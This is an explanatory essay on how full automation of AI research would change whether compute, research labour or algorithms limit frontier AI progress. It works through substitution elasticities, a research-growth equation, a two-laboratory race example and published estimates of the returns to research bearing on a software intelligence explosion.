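# How automating AI research would change which input limits frontier AI progress

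## The inputs to frontier AI and what it means for one to be the limit

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build them from the same inputs: specialised chips, the electricity to run them, researchers, algorithms and data. How fast frontier AI improves depends on how much of each input the companies can get and how well one input can substitute for another.

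AI systems have begun to do some of AI researchers' work. If they come to do all of it, a company could buy research labour much as it buys computing time, and skilled people might stop being scarce. People who study the question disagree about which input would then limit progress. Some expect computing power to be nearly the only limit. Others expect automated researchers to improve algorithms so fast that a fixed stock of chips could do more and more. Those who doubt both views expect human judgement or data to stay scarce.

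### How the inputs combine

Chips and energy together supply compute, the computing power of AI chips, which engineers measure in operations or in chips running for a given time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosures come to about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, the last of which is enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

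Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a capable model, including the network's design and the training procedure. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures their quality and doubles when the same result needs half the compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by A, so a company that triples both its chips and A has nine times as much effective compute. Data is the text, code and worked tasks from which a model learns. Less is publicly known about data than about the other inputs, because laboratories publish almost nothing about what they pay for it.

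Researchers affect the finished model mostly through A. They think of a change, test it in a trial run and keep it if it works. Trial runs need chips too, so it helps to split compute by use. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a released model. Experimental compute goes into trial runs that test research ideas. Inference compute runs a model after training, either for a paying customer or for the laboratory itself, as when a coding agent writes an experiment for a researcher. Laboratories' own use of inference is growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that coding-agent spending by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month.

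Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on inference. It put the final runs for the models OpenAI released or announced around 2024 at about $500 million in total, or 10% of the research and development compute spending. For GPT-4.5, Epoch based its estimate on the likely size of the chip cluster, the length of the run and the rental price of chips. For the others, including GPT-4o, it estimated how many operations the training took and converted that into a cost. The annual totals are approximate because they rest on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year ended.

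The other 90% includes synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI trained and never released, so experimental compute in the strict sense is some unknown part of it, although people often call all of it experiments. The split between "research" and "training" in OpenAI's own accounts doesn't show how large that part is. The press reports behind Epoch's estimate give $1 billion for research (spread over several years) and $3 billion for training, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) accordingly assumes one dollar of research compute for every three of training compute. Epoch's bottom-up count of the final runs would instead put the ratio at about nine dollars of research compute for every one of training compute.

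Other companies look similar. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending on research compute. Final runs took 22.6% of it at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, on budgets of $141 million and $216 million. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, without which it drops to about 12%. Companies behind the frontier can copy what already works, which might let them skip much of the experimenting and devote a larger share to final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. These figures are all shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed.

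Serving customers competes with research for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, with a smaller share going to research than in 2024. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use.

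### Holding up progress and deciding who leads

When people call compute "the bottleneck", they may mean that it limits how fast the whole field progresses, or that it explains why one developer is ahead of another. An input can limit everyone without explaining who is ahead. Suppose two bakeries each have one identical oven and more customers than they can serve. The ovens limit how much bread both can make, and another baker in either kitchen would add almost nothing. One bakery still charges twice as much and sells out first, because its baker is better. If one owner then buys four more ovens, ovens still limit the total supply of bread, but they now also explain why one bakery is ahead.

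From here on, "binding input" means the input whose shortage limits progress now, so that adding more of the others helps little. The input that decides who leads is the one in which the leader differs from the other laboratories. Claims about the two need different evidence. To show that compute is binding, one has to show that more chips would speed up research and more researchers would not. The claim that compute decides who leads requires evidence that laboratories with more compute are ahead, and that this isn't because good laboratories attract the money to buy chips.

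Direct testimony about which input is the limit is patchy. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published a survey of more than 400 AI researchers in 2023, and more of them said their choice of projects was limited by talent than by compute. Lack of data was also a more common reason for dropping a project than lack of compute. The survey is a fair picture of AI research at large three years ago but a poor guide to the frontier, because the heaviest users of compute worried about it most, and frontier laboratories use more than anyone. Anthropic's prospectus is more recent and more relevant. In it, the company states that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute it has, and that it runs all its compute as one shared pool. A chip used for research is therefore one that some customer would have paid to use.

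### Complements and substitutes

A shortage of one input can limit progress when other inputs can't easily replace it. Economists measure how easily inputs replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, like bakers and ovens, and past a certain point extra bakers add little without more ovens. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, like kneading by hand and by machine, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

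As a numerical example, suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of research labour and one of experimental compute, which carry equal weight and together make one unit of research effort. Its labour then multiplies while its compute stays fixed. This is roughly what would happen if AI systems took over research while the number of chips available for experiments stayed the same.

| σ | Effort with 10× the labour | Effort with 100× the labour | Gain from a further 1% of labour, at 100× |
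| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 0.91% |

At σ = 0.5, having a hundred times as many researchers nearly doubles research effort, and adding even more can never raise it beyond double because compute is fixed. At σ = 2, the same increase in researchers multiplies research effort by thirty, and adding more can raise it without limit.

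Either case is easy to imagine in AI research. Whitfill and Wu point out that more thinking can replace some experiments, because researchers with more time can choose and design their experiments more carefully, or run small ones first. But someone eventually has to test whether an idea works at scale, which takes chips.

### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu put these pieces into one equation, a version of a standard model of how research adds to knowledge:

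Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

- Ȧ ("A-dot") is the amount by which algorithmic efficiency rises per unit of time. It is an absolute increase, not a percentage.
- θ is a constant that sets the general productivity of research.
- A^φ stands for the effect of past progress on the next step. The exponent φ can make further improvement harder or easier to find.
- F(K, L) is research effort, which combines experimental compute K and research labour L.
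- λ, which is at most 1, is a penalty for working in parallel. With λ = 0.5, four times the effort at the same moment gives only twice the progress, because teams duplicate one another's work.

For F they choose a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, the same one that produced the table:

F(K, L) = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, which is one half in the example above. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). Keeping σ constant is a convenience. Nobody knows whether experiments would remain as easy to replace with thought if labour grew a hundredfold, and the interesting cases lie far outside anything a laboratory has tried.

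Automation increases research labour, L. If an AI system can do everything a human researcher does, and one copy of it needs c/A units of compute to run, then a laboratory with H human researchers and K_inf units of inference compute has L = H + A·K_inf/c. Better algorithms reduce the compute each copy needs, so a rise in A increases research labour, which in turn raises A.

The term A^φ determines whether "ideas get harder to find." Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows that the percentage growth of A is proportional to A^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, that term shrinks as A rises, so the same people with the same chips deliver a smaller percentage gain every year. If φ and λ are both 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the old level of effort produces half the old growth rate, and the laboratory needs four times the effort to restore it. With φ = 0 and the same λ, it would need sixteen times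 the effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2020 work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, which found φ well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has taken ever more research.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation, r = λ/(1−φ). In the example with φ = 0.5, r is 1, so A doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. With φ = 0, r is 0.5, so each doubling of A takes two doublings of effort.

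The formula is useful because λ and φ are hard to observe separately, while r is somewhat easier to observe. When A grows at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency, laboratory staff and experimental compute all to have roughly tripled each year, which puts r near 1 regardless of how staff and compute are weighted. These figures are rough, and the one for staff counts all employees.

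### What spending says about the pull of each input

When staff and compute grow at different speeds, the weights do matter, and spending is the best available clue to them. Suppose a laboratory spends $75 on compute for every $25 on staff. If an extra dollar of compute bought more progress than an extra dollar of staff, its managers could get more progress for the same money by moving a dollar from staff to compute. They would keep shifting money until the last dollar spent on each bought the same amount of progress. At that point, 1% more compute costs three times as much as 1% more staff, so it must also add three times as much progress. If 1% more of both adds 1% to research effort, compute accounts for 0.75% and staff for 0.25%.

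Cunningham and colleagues show more generally that when a firm minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1% (the elasticity of output to that input).

The clearest figures on staff and compute spending come from the two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and were compiled by Epoch AI in February 2026. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Staff therefore made up about 25% of the total at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, including people who do no research. A 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model.

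Anthropic's spending is harder to interpret. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives its compute and infrastructure bill for 2025 as $7.33 billion, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, but that bill includes the cost of serving customers. Staff costs are also incomplete, because as of June 2026 Anthropic had not yet booked any cost for the share awards that depend on its stock-market listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that $23.7 billion of this expense is still to come, over a weighted average of about 2.1 years. Spreading it evenly, which is crude, gives about $11 billion a year before salaries. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was buying compute for training, research and internal use at a pace of about $12 billion a year. Although the awards go to sales staff as well as researchers, a staff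 share of one quarter looks too low for Anthropic in that period, and something near a half is possible.

The balance has probably shifted towards compute since then. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's total compute spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and growing fourfold a year. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At the third-quarter rate, it spends roughly $7.5 million a year on compute per employee, including compute used to serve customers.

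The cost-share rule can mislead for two reasons. It assumes that a laboratory can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price, and Anthropic evidently can't, since it contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and still runs short. A company that would buy more chips at today's price if it could is getting more from its last dollar of compute than from its last dollar of staff, so compute's effect on progress is larger than its share of spending. Managers can also misjudge what an input is worth, in which case the shares reflect their beliefs, which are still somewhat informative.

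The more serious limitation is that a share describes only the present mix. In the table above, labour and compute each start with a pull of 0.5 whatever σ is, but after a hundredfold rise in labour, labour's pull is 0.01 in one row and 0.91 in another. One year's accounts can't tell us which row applies. Estimating σ requires data on how firms change their mix as compute gets cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu use this approach and get 2.58 or roughly zero, depending on how they count compute.

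Automation would increase one input more than any other: the inference compute that runs AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data from any laboratory on its spending on this input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months, but outsiders don't know the starting share.

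## The case that compute would decide nearly everything

If AI systems could do all of a researcher's work, the chips that run a laboratory's experiments and final training runs would also run its researchers. Some people conclude that computing power would then be almost the only input that mattered. They expect that the laboratory with the most chips would run the most automated researchers, find the new algorithms, and pull ahead.

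### Who holds this view

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out an early version of this case in 2017 in "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He repeated it in February 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*. He said that cleverness and new techniques matter little compared with about seven other things. His list starts with raw compute, followed by the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical matters related to numerical stability. This is a claim about what makes a trained model good, and two of the seven items concern data, so it is weaker than the view that compute decides nearly everything. Amodei made the link to automated research in a 2025 essay on export controls, which Whitfill and Wu quote. He wrote that because AI systems can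 eventually help to make smarter AI systems, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "a whole research lab in a data center", with people still setting the goals. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he predicts that a handful of people would then do work that once took very large organisations. He calls the result "extremely concentrated power".

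Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, goes further in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He thinks "every force is screeching towards centralization" and expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028 if present trends continue. In his view, the pace of AI would then depend less on how fast engineers work than on how much the rest of the world allows.

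Among policy analysts, the clearest statement comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Its essay *Compute is a Strategic Resource* predicts that compute may become "directly convertible into many forms of cognitive labor" over the coming decade or decades. It also quotes an unnamed researcher who calls compute "the primary means of production of the future". The hedged prediction about labour comes only at the end, and most of the essay is about the present, when compute is already AI companies' largest expense.

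Economists have developed the models behind this argument, but most have not drawn its conclusion. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, comes closest in his algebra. His paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that once AI can do enough of the work, a laboratory's research capacity is the number of its human researchers plus the number its chips can stand in for. But he goes on to argue that the speed of algorithmic progress is the most important thing to measure.

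Some forecasts leave out human researchers. The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. It forecasts the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled human would need. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth in task length. In a rough check that adds human researchers to the model, the growth in task length falls by about 45% instead. Including researchers therefore changes this forecast little, although this is partly because compute also affects task length directly, through bigger training runs.

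### How research labour turns into compute

After automation, research labour is L = H + A·K_inf/c, the human staff plus the copies that inference compute can run.

A rough estimate suggests that H would be small. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes for the sake of argument that a gigawatt of chips could run the equivalent of about a million office workers. Dylan Patel estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026. If both figures were right, 1% of one company's chips could run 50,000 AI researchers, while Anthropic employs about 5,300 people. At 10% of the chips, the AI researchers would outnumber Anthropic's employees by nearly a hundred to one. H would still be small if the supposition were wrong by a factor of ten.

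Without H, L = A·K_inf/c. The other input to research effort is experimental compute, K. Both inputs now come from one stock of chips, which the laboratory's managers divide between them.

If two laboratories have equal algorithms and divide their compute in the same proportions, but one has m times as much compute, the larger one has m times the experimental compute and m times as many automated researchers. Whitfill and Wu's function for research effort, F(K, L), has constant returns to scale, so multiplying both inputs by m multiplies research effort by m. This holds for any elasticity of substitution, σ, because σ matters only when one input grows relative to the other, and here they grow together.

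While people do the research, adding chips does not add staff, so doubling compute less than doubles effort. With equal weights, it raises effort by a third if σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 46% if σ is 2. After automation, doubling compute doubles effort in every case. The speed of progress still rises by somewhat less than effort does, because of the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 0.8, doubling effort makes progress 1.74 times as fast.

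This also explains why the argument survives the objection that experiments, not ideas, hold AI research back, which defeats simpler arguments based on large numbers of AI researchers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports what five current or former employees of leading AI companies said in March 2024 when asked to imagine that AI had fully automated their work. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main remaining constraint. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* cites a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models, who guessed that the programme would go perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. Taken literally, this one person's offhand guess means that 1% more compute speeds up progress by about 0.7% even with today's human staff, which is a large effect. All of this is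 compatible with the view that compute decides everything, because a laboratory that cannot run enough experiments is short of chips.

If the derivation is right, developers' accounts should show spending shifting from staff to compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report compute as a percentage of their AI research and development spending, because that percentage should rise as AI takes over human work. The two Chinese developers whose accounts are public still spend about a quarter of the total on staff, a share that should shrink towards nothing if the argument holds. If it stayed the same while laboratories ran hundreds of thousands of automated researchers, some part of the human contribution would evidently have no substitute.

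### A race between two laboratories

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect on a race. Laboratory C has twice the chips of Laboratory P, and P has twice the researchers of C. Both start with equally good algorithms. Let λ = 0.8 and φ = 0, let compute and labour have equal weights, and let σ = 1, so that research effort is the square root of the product of compute and labour.

While people do the research, C's effort is √(2 × 1) and P's is √(1 × 2), or about 1.41 each, so their algorithms improve at the same rate. C can train a model with twice the compute, but P's larger staff offsets that advantage in research.

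Then both laboratories automate research completely and their human staff stop counting. Leaving out constants, labour is now A × K, so research effort is √(K × A × K), which is K × √A. Raising this to the power of 0.8 gives

Ȧ = constant × K^0.8 × A^0.4

On the first day, C improves its algorithms 1.74 times as fast as P. Better algorithms then let C run more researchers on the same chips, and the gap widens. In the equation's exact solution, A^0.6 rises each year by a fixed amount proportional to K^0.8. After long enough, A is therefore proportional to K^(0.8/0.6), or K^(4/3). C has twice the compute, so its algorithmic efficiency approaches 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, times P's.

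| Gain in P's algorithmic efficiency since automation | Gain in C's | C's efficiency relative to P's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 2.9× | 1.5 |
| 10× | 21× | 2.1 |
| 100× | 241× | 2.4 |
| in the limit | | 2.5 |

C also has twice as many chips as P, so it has about five times P's effective compute and can run about five times as many automated researchers.

Under these assumptions, P's old advantage in people gives it only a temporary lead, even if it had produced better algorithms before automation. Suppose years of better research had left P with algorithms three times as good as C's on the day of automation. C catches up by the time P has improved its own by a further factor of 2.3, and the long-run ratio is still 2.5 in C's favour.

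The value of σ made no difference to research effort at equal algorithms. C also ends up ahead at any σ, but σ makes a large difference to how wide the gap becomes. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit both laboratories, extra copies add nothing, and C's algorithms settle at 1.7 times as good as P's. If σ is above 1, copies can replace experiments and the feedback through A works at full strength. C's long-run advantage is then 2^4, or 16, although the gap takes far longer to open.

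Amodei stressed in his Dwarkesh Podcast interview that returns to compute are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling adds about the same step in capability, so a fivefold lead in effective compute doesn't make a model five times as good. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put the growth of effective training compute at more than tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, a fivefold lead is about eight months of progress. Eight months could matter a great deal if the leader's systems were improving quickly, but it is a smaller advantage than "decides nearly everything" suggests.

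### How a lead in chips can pay for more chips

The two laboratories in the example have a fixed number of chips. In practice, a company with better models earns more money and buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model of AI progress. More capable AI raises output, output pays for compute, and compute raises capability again. They point out that the loop can run inside a single firm without noticeably affecting the wider economy.

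Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a megawatt of computing capacity usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year and that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Less successful developers earn much less from the same chips, so OpenAI and Anthropic can outbid them. He estimates that the two companies are taking about 30% of the capacity added worldwide in 2026 and will be taking half of new capacity by the end of 2027. His forecast for 2028 is less certain. He thinks that to reach 100 gigawatts between them, they would have to take 70% to 80% of that year's new capacity and pay perhaps two to four times today's price, which they could afford only if governments let them keep releasing their best models.

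He also believes that laboratories are moving chips from customers to research. Anthropic kept adding capacity every month while its revenue growth slowed, and he concludes that the extra chips must have gone to research. But Patel also says that safety concerns have led companies to hold back their strongest models, which would slow revenue growth whatever they did with the chips.

Amodei sees a weaker incentive to put compute into research. Because the returns are logarithmic, he expects companies to settle at something like half their compute for research and training. Beyond that, he says, a company may do better to spend the next $20 billion on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He would have little reason to mention engineers if he expected AI running on chips to supply research labour within a year or two, though he was describing a stylised industry and not a fully automated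 laboratory.

### What has to be true for the argument to work

The argument depends most on AI replacing researchers completely. Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, all of which people can do and a share α of which AI can do. He finds that if there are H human researchers and the chips can stand in for X more, research capacity is the simple sum H + X only when α is at least X/(H + X). AI has to be able to do 90% of the tasks when there are nine automated researchers for every human, and 99% when there are 99. The more copies a laboratory runs, the larger the share of tasks AI has to be able to do before every copy is fully useful.

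Below that threshold the tasks that only people can do set a ceiling, however many chips the laboratory has. With 90% of tasks automated and Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for how easily one task replaces another, research capacity can never exceed about 370 times what the human staff could do alone. That is a very high ceiling, but it is proportional to the number of humans. In the race above, P has twice the staff and therefore twice the ceiling. If chips became abundant in both laboratories while a tenth of the work still needed people, P would end up doing twice as much research as C. The order of the two laboratories flips according to whether AI can do the last part of the job. (Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show how soon experiments would hold both of them back.)

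Replacing researchers also means matching the best of them. The formula for L adds up copies as if enough weak researchers always equalled a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Inference Magazine goes further, arguing that because copies take chips away from experiments, a laboratory should run none unless their ideas are better than those of the best humans. That follows only if extra ideas of the same quality are worth nothing (σ = 0). At σ = 1, a laboratory that gave 1% of its chips to copies and got ten times as many researchers would roughly triple its research effort. The magazine's conclusion is too strong, but much does depend on the quality of the copies.

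The argument also requires that algorithms be equal across laboratories or spread quickly between them. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, methods reach laboratories with less compute when researchers gossip, change jobs or reconstruct a rival's method from public information. News that something works may also persuade others to put in the effort. This spread keeps a small laboratory with better algorithms from holding on to its advantage, so chips remain the main difference. It also removes the advantage a larger laboratory would gain by doing more research. If everyone soon had C's algorithms, C's lead in effective compute would stay at two and never reach five. Compute would then limit how fast the whole field moved, and the leader would be ahead by no more than its extra chips.

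Something like this may already be happening between the United States and China. Dylan Patel estimates that the leading Chinese laboratories, apart from ByteDance's, have 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than five gigawatts by the end of 2026, at least 25 times as much. Yet he thinks their models aren't far behind, and he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "right now this difference in compute doesn't matter that much". This may be partly because final training runs are small. He estimates that the initial training run for Anthropic's Mythos model used under 200 megawatts for about two months. A follower that already knows what to do has nearly enough compute for that, and it can skip much of the earlier research.

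Automation could slow the spread of ideas between companies or speed it up. Automated researchers don't change jobs or talk to friends at other companies, and Patel thinks a laboratory whose progress was accelerating might keep its best model private for six months. Amodei raises the opposite possibility, that models able to build other models could spread through the economy until no company had an advantage. He thinks this would happen long after systems match human experts.

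Chips also have to move freely between serving customers, running experiments and running automated researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows how freely they do, and even the present split is uncertain. Inference Magazine guessed in early 2025 that laboratories used about 60% of their compute for customers, 30% for training the next model and 10% for experiments. Patel's more recent figures are 40% for customers, 10% for developing the next model and 50% for research. A reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk disputed that research and customers draw on the same chips from day to day, saying that each research team has a budget fixed in advance and always queues enough experiments to use all of it. That contradicts Anthropic's description of its compute as one shared pool, though the two may describe different companies or periods.

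Over a year or two, revenue is probably a bigger obstacle than scheduling. Dwarkesh Patel considered the case of a company with 20 gigawatts that earns $100 billion a year from each gigawatt it rents out as AI services. If it moved another tenth of its chips to research, it would give up $200 billion a year in revenue and have to explain that to its shareholders. The derivation depends on the compute used for research, so a smaller company can close some of the gap by using a smaller share of its chips for commercial services. A laboratory that uses 80% of its chips for research has as much research compute as one with twice the chips that uses 40%.

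Finally, the argument depends on growth not being explosive. Whitfill and Wu show that when σ = 1, algorithms improve explosively if φ + (1−γ)λ is greater than 1. In the race between C and P the sum is 0.4, which is why P's head start faded. When the sum is above 1, as in a software intelligence explosion, head starts grow. With φ at 0.9 and everything else the same, the sum would be 1.3. P could then win with half the chips if its algorithms were a little over six times as good as C's on the day of automation. That is a large head start, but P would need less of one if the sum were higher or the gap in chips narrower. In such a world, having the best algorithms at the moment of automation could matter as much as the size of the data centre, and people would have developed those algorithms.

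### Where algorithms come back in

Even without H, the formula for labour still includes algorithmic efficiency, which accounts for a good part of the growth in the automated workforce. Dwarkesh Patel observes that chip capacity at the leading companies is growing four- to fivefold a year and that the compute needed for a given level of capability is falling by a factor of three a year. He multiplies the two and rounds down to tenfold growth a year in the number of AI workers a company can run. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms contribute about two fifths of that growth and chips contribute the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse use similar trends when they say that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans.

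Doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, helps less than doubling chips, because it gives the laboratory twice as many automated researchers but no more chips for experiments. At σ = 1 with equal weights, doubling chips doubles research effort, while doubling A multiplies it by 1.41. Doubling A adds even less if σ is well below 1, and nearly as much as doubling chips if σ is well above 1.

People who think compute decides nearly everything can accept that insight matters, because they claim that laboratories will come to produce it with chips. In the race between C and P, algorithms account for more than half of C's final lead in effective compute, and C gets those algorithms only because it has more chips. IAPS makes a similar argument from history. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of GPT-4, from 2023, for roughly a tenth of the training cost. Developers everywhere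 responded to such savings by training larger models and serving more customers, not by buying fewer chips. This is good evidence that cheaper training doesn't reduce demand for compute, but weaker evidence that compute decides who leads, since a company with a much smaller budget had caught up with a model less than two years old.

If chips produce research insight, the result also depends heavily on how well automated research works. In the example, a tenfold gain in A multiplies the automated staff by ten on the same hardware. If such gains came quickly enough, a laboratory could get most of its growth from software, and its chip stock would limit it much less.

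## The case that better software would loosen the hold of compute

If automated researchers improved algorithms quickly enough, a laboratory could keep building more capable models on the chips it already had. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call the strongest version of this a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps accelerating AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. They use "software" to mean everything about an AI system apart from the hardware, including its training data, training after the main run, and the tools that surround the model.

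On this view, the number of chips determines how many automated researchers a laboratory starts with, but most of the later gains come from what those researchers discover. The first laboratory to automate its research, or the one with the best algorithms at the time, could then advance faster than a rival with more hardware. This depends on whether the extra research labour from better algorithms outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

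### The feedback loop and its threshold

Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with an imaginary lab where AI systems do all the research and make progress by writing papers. At first the lab's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the algorithms are efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips, and later four, then eight. The easy discoveries come first, so each doubling takes more papers than the one before.

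| Papers for each doubling | Researchers at work | Months for each doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 6, 18 (tripling) | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2, 4, 8 (doubling) | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 (rising by half) | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

If the number of papers needed triples each time, progress slows. If it rises by only half, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress speeds up. The intervals then shrink so quickly that they add up to eight months, at which point the arithmetic gives infinite progress. Some physical limit would stop this first.

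The returns to research, r, determine which case applies. The three rows correspond to r values of about 0.6, 1 and 1.7, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, yet the algorithms still become roughly 30 times as good in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, the next three doublings take 19 days, 12 days and less than eight days.

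Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that the imaginary laboratory never runs an experiment, which makes the case look stronger than it is. If compute is fixed, extra automated researchers raise research effort only through labour's weight in the research equation, 1−γ. With σ = 1, the condition for acceleration is therefore (1−γ)r > 1, which is Whitfill and Wu's condition in another form. If experiments have half the weight, r has to exceed 2, and if they have two thirds, it has to exceed 3. From here on, r_L stands for (1−γ)r, the returns to research when only labour grows, and its threshold is always 1.

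If σ is below 1, acceleration eventually stops whatever r is, because a fixed supply of experiments limits what extra thinking can achieve. At σ = 0.83, for example, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold, according to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. As long as people still have to do part of the work, Tadepalli's ceiling on research capacity applies too.

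In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, a small gain grows from one generation of models to the next, and if it is below 1, the gain dies away. In his basic model, more chips or money speed everything up but leave the ratio unchanged. Fast progress therefore doesn't show that a laboratory's ratio is above 1, since a rich laboratory can improve quickly without reaching that threshold. A laboratory that has just crossed it may also notice no change.

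Burtsev also shows that the time needed to build each new generation limits the acceleration. With a ratio of 1.5 and six months between generations, a small advantage takes about ten months to double, however much research the laboratory does in between.

### Published estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's estimates of r for several fields. Ho and Whitfill (2025) add two estimates for language models in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*.

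| Field | Estimate of r | What the estimate compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | Compute needed to train image classifiers, 2012 to 2022, and number of researchers |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Data needed to reach a given skill, and number of researchers |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Efficiency of chess programs, and number of researchers |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency of solvers, and number of researchers |
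| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | Efficiency of solvers, and number of researchers |
| Language models, from papers | Above the vision estimate, with a wide range | Training efficiency, and papers on language processing |
| Language models, from OpenAI's inputs | About 0.96 | Training efficiency, and OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022 |

The 5th-to-95th-percentile range for computer vision includes values well below and well above 1. Eth and Davidson give this estimate more weight than those for chess or the mathematical solvers because computer vision is closer to frontier AI.

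Ho and Whitfill distrust their own figures for language models. One estimate counts papers on language processing, so it misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a feature of today's language models that owes much to work on computer vision. The other uses OpenAI's staff and compute, which leaves out academic research. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than companies' inputs, so including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also have only an average rate of algorithmic progress, so they have to assume the rate was constant.

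The estimate from OpenAI's inputs would be much lower if compute stopped growing. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled. With a weight of two thirds on compute, r is about 0.96. Without compute growth, only the one-third weight on labour would count, and r_L would be about 0.32. The same correction lowers the vision estimate from 1.4 to about 0.5, and even the top of its range to 0.8.

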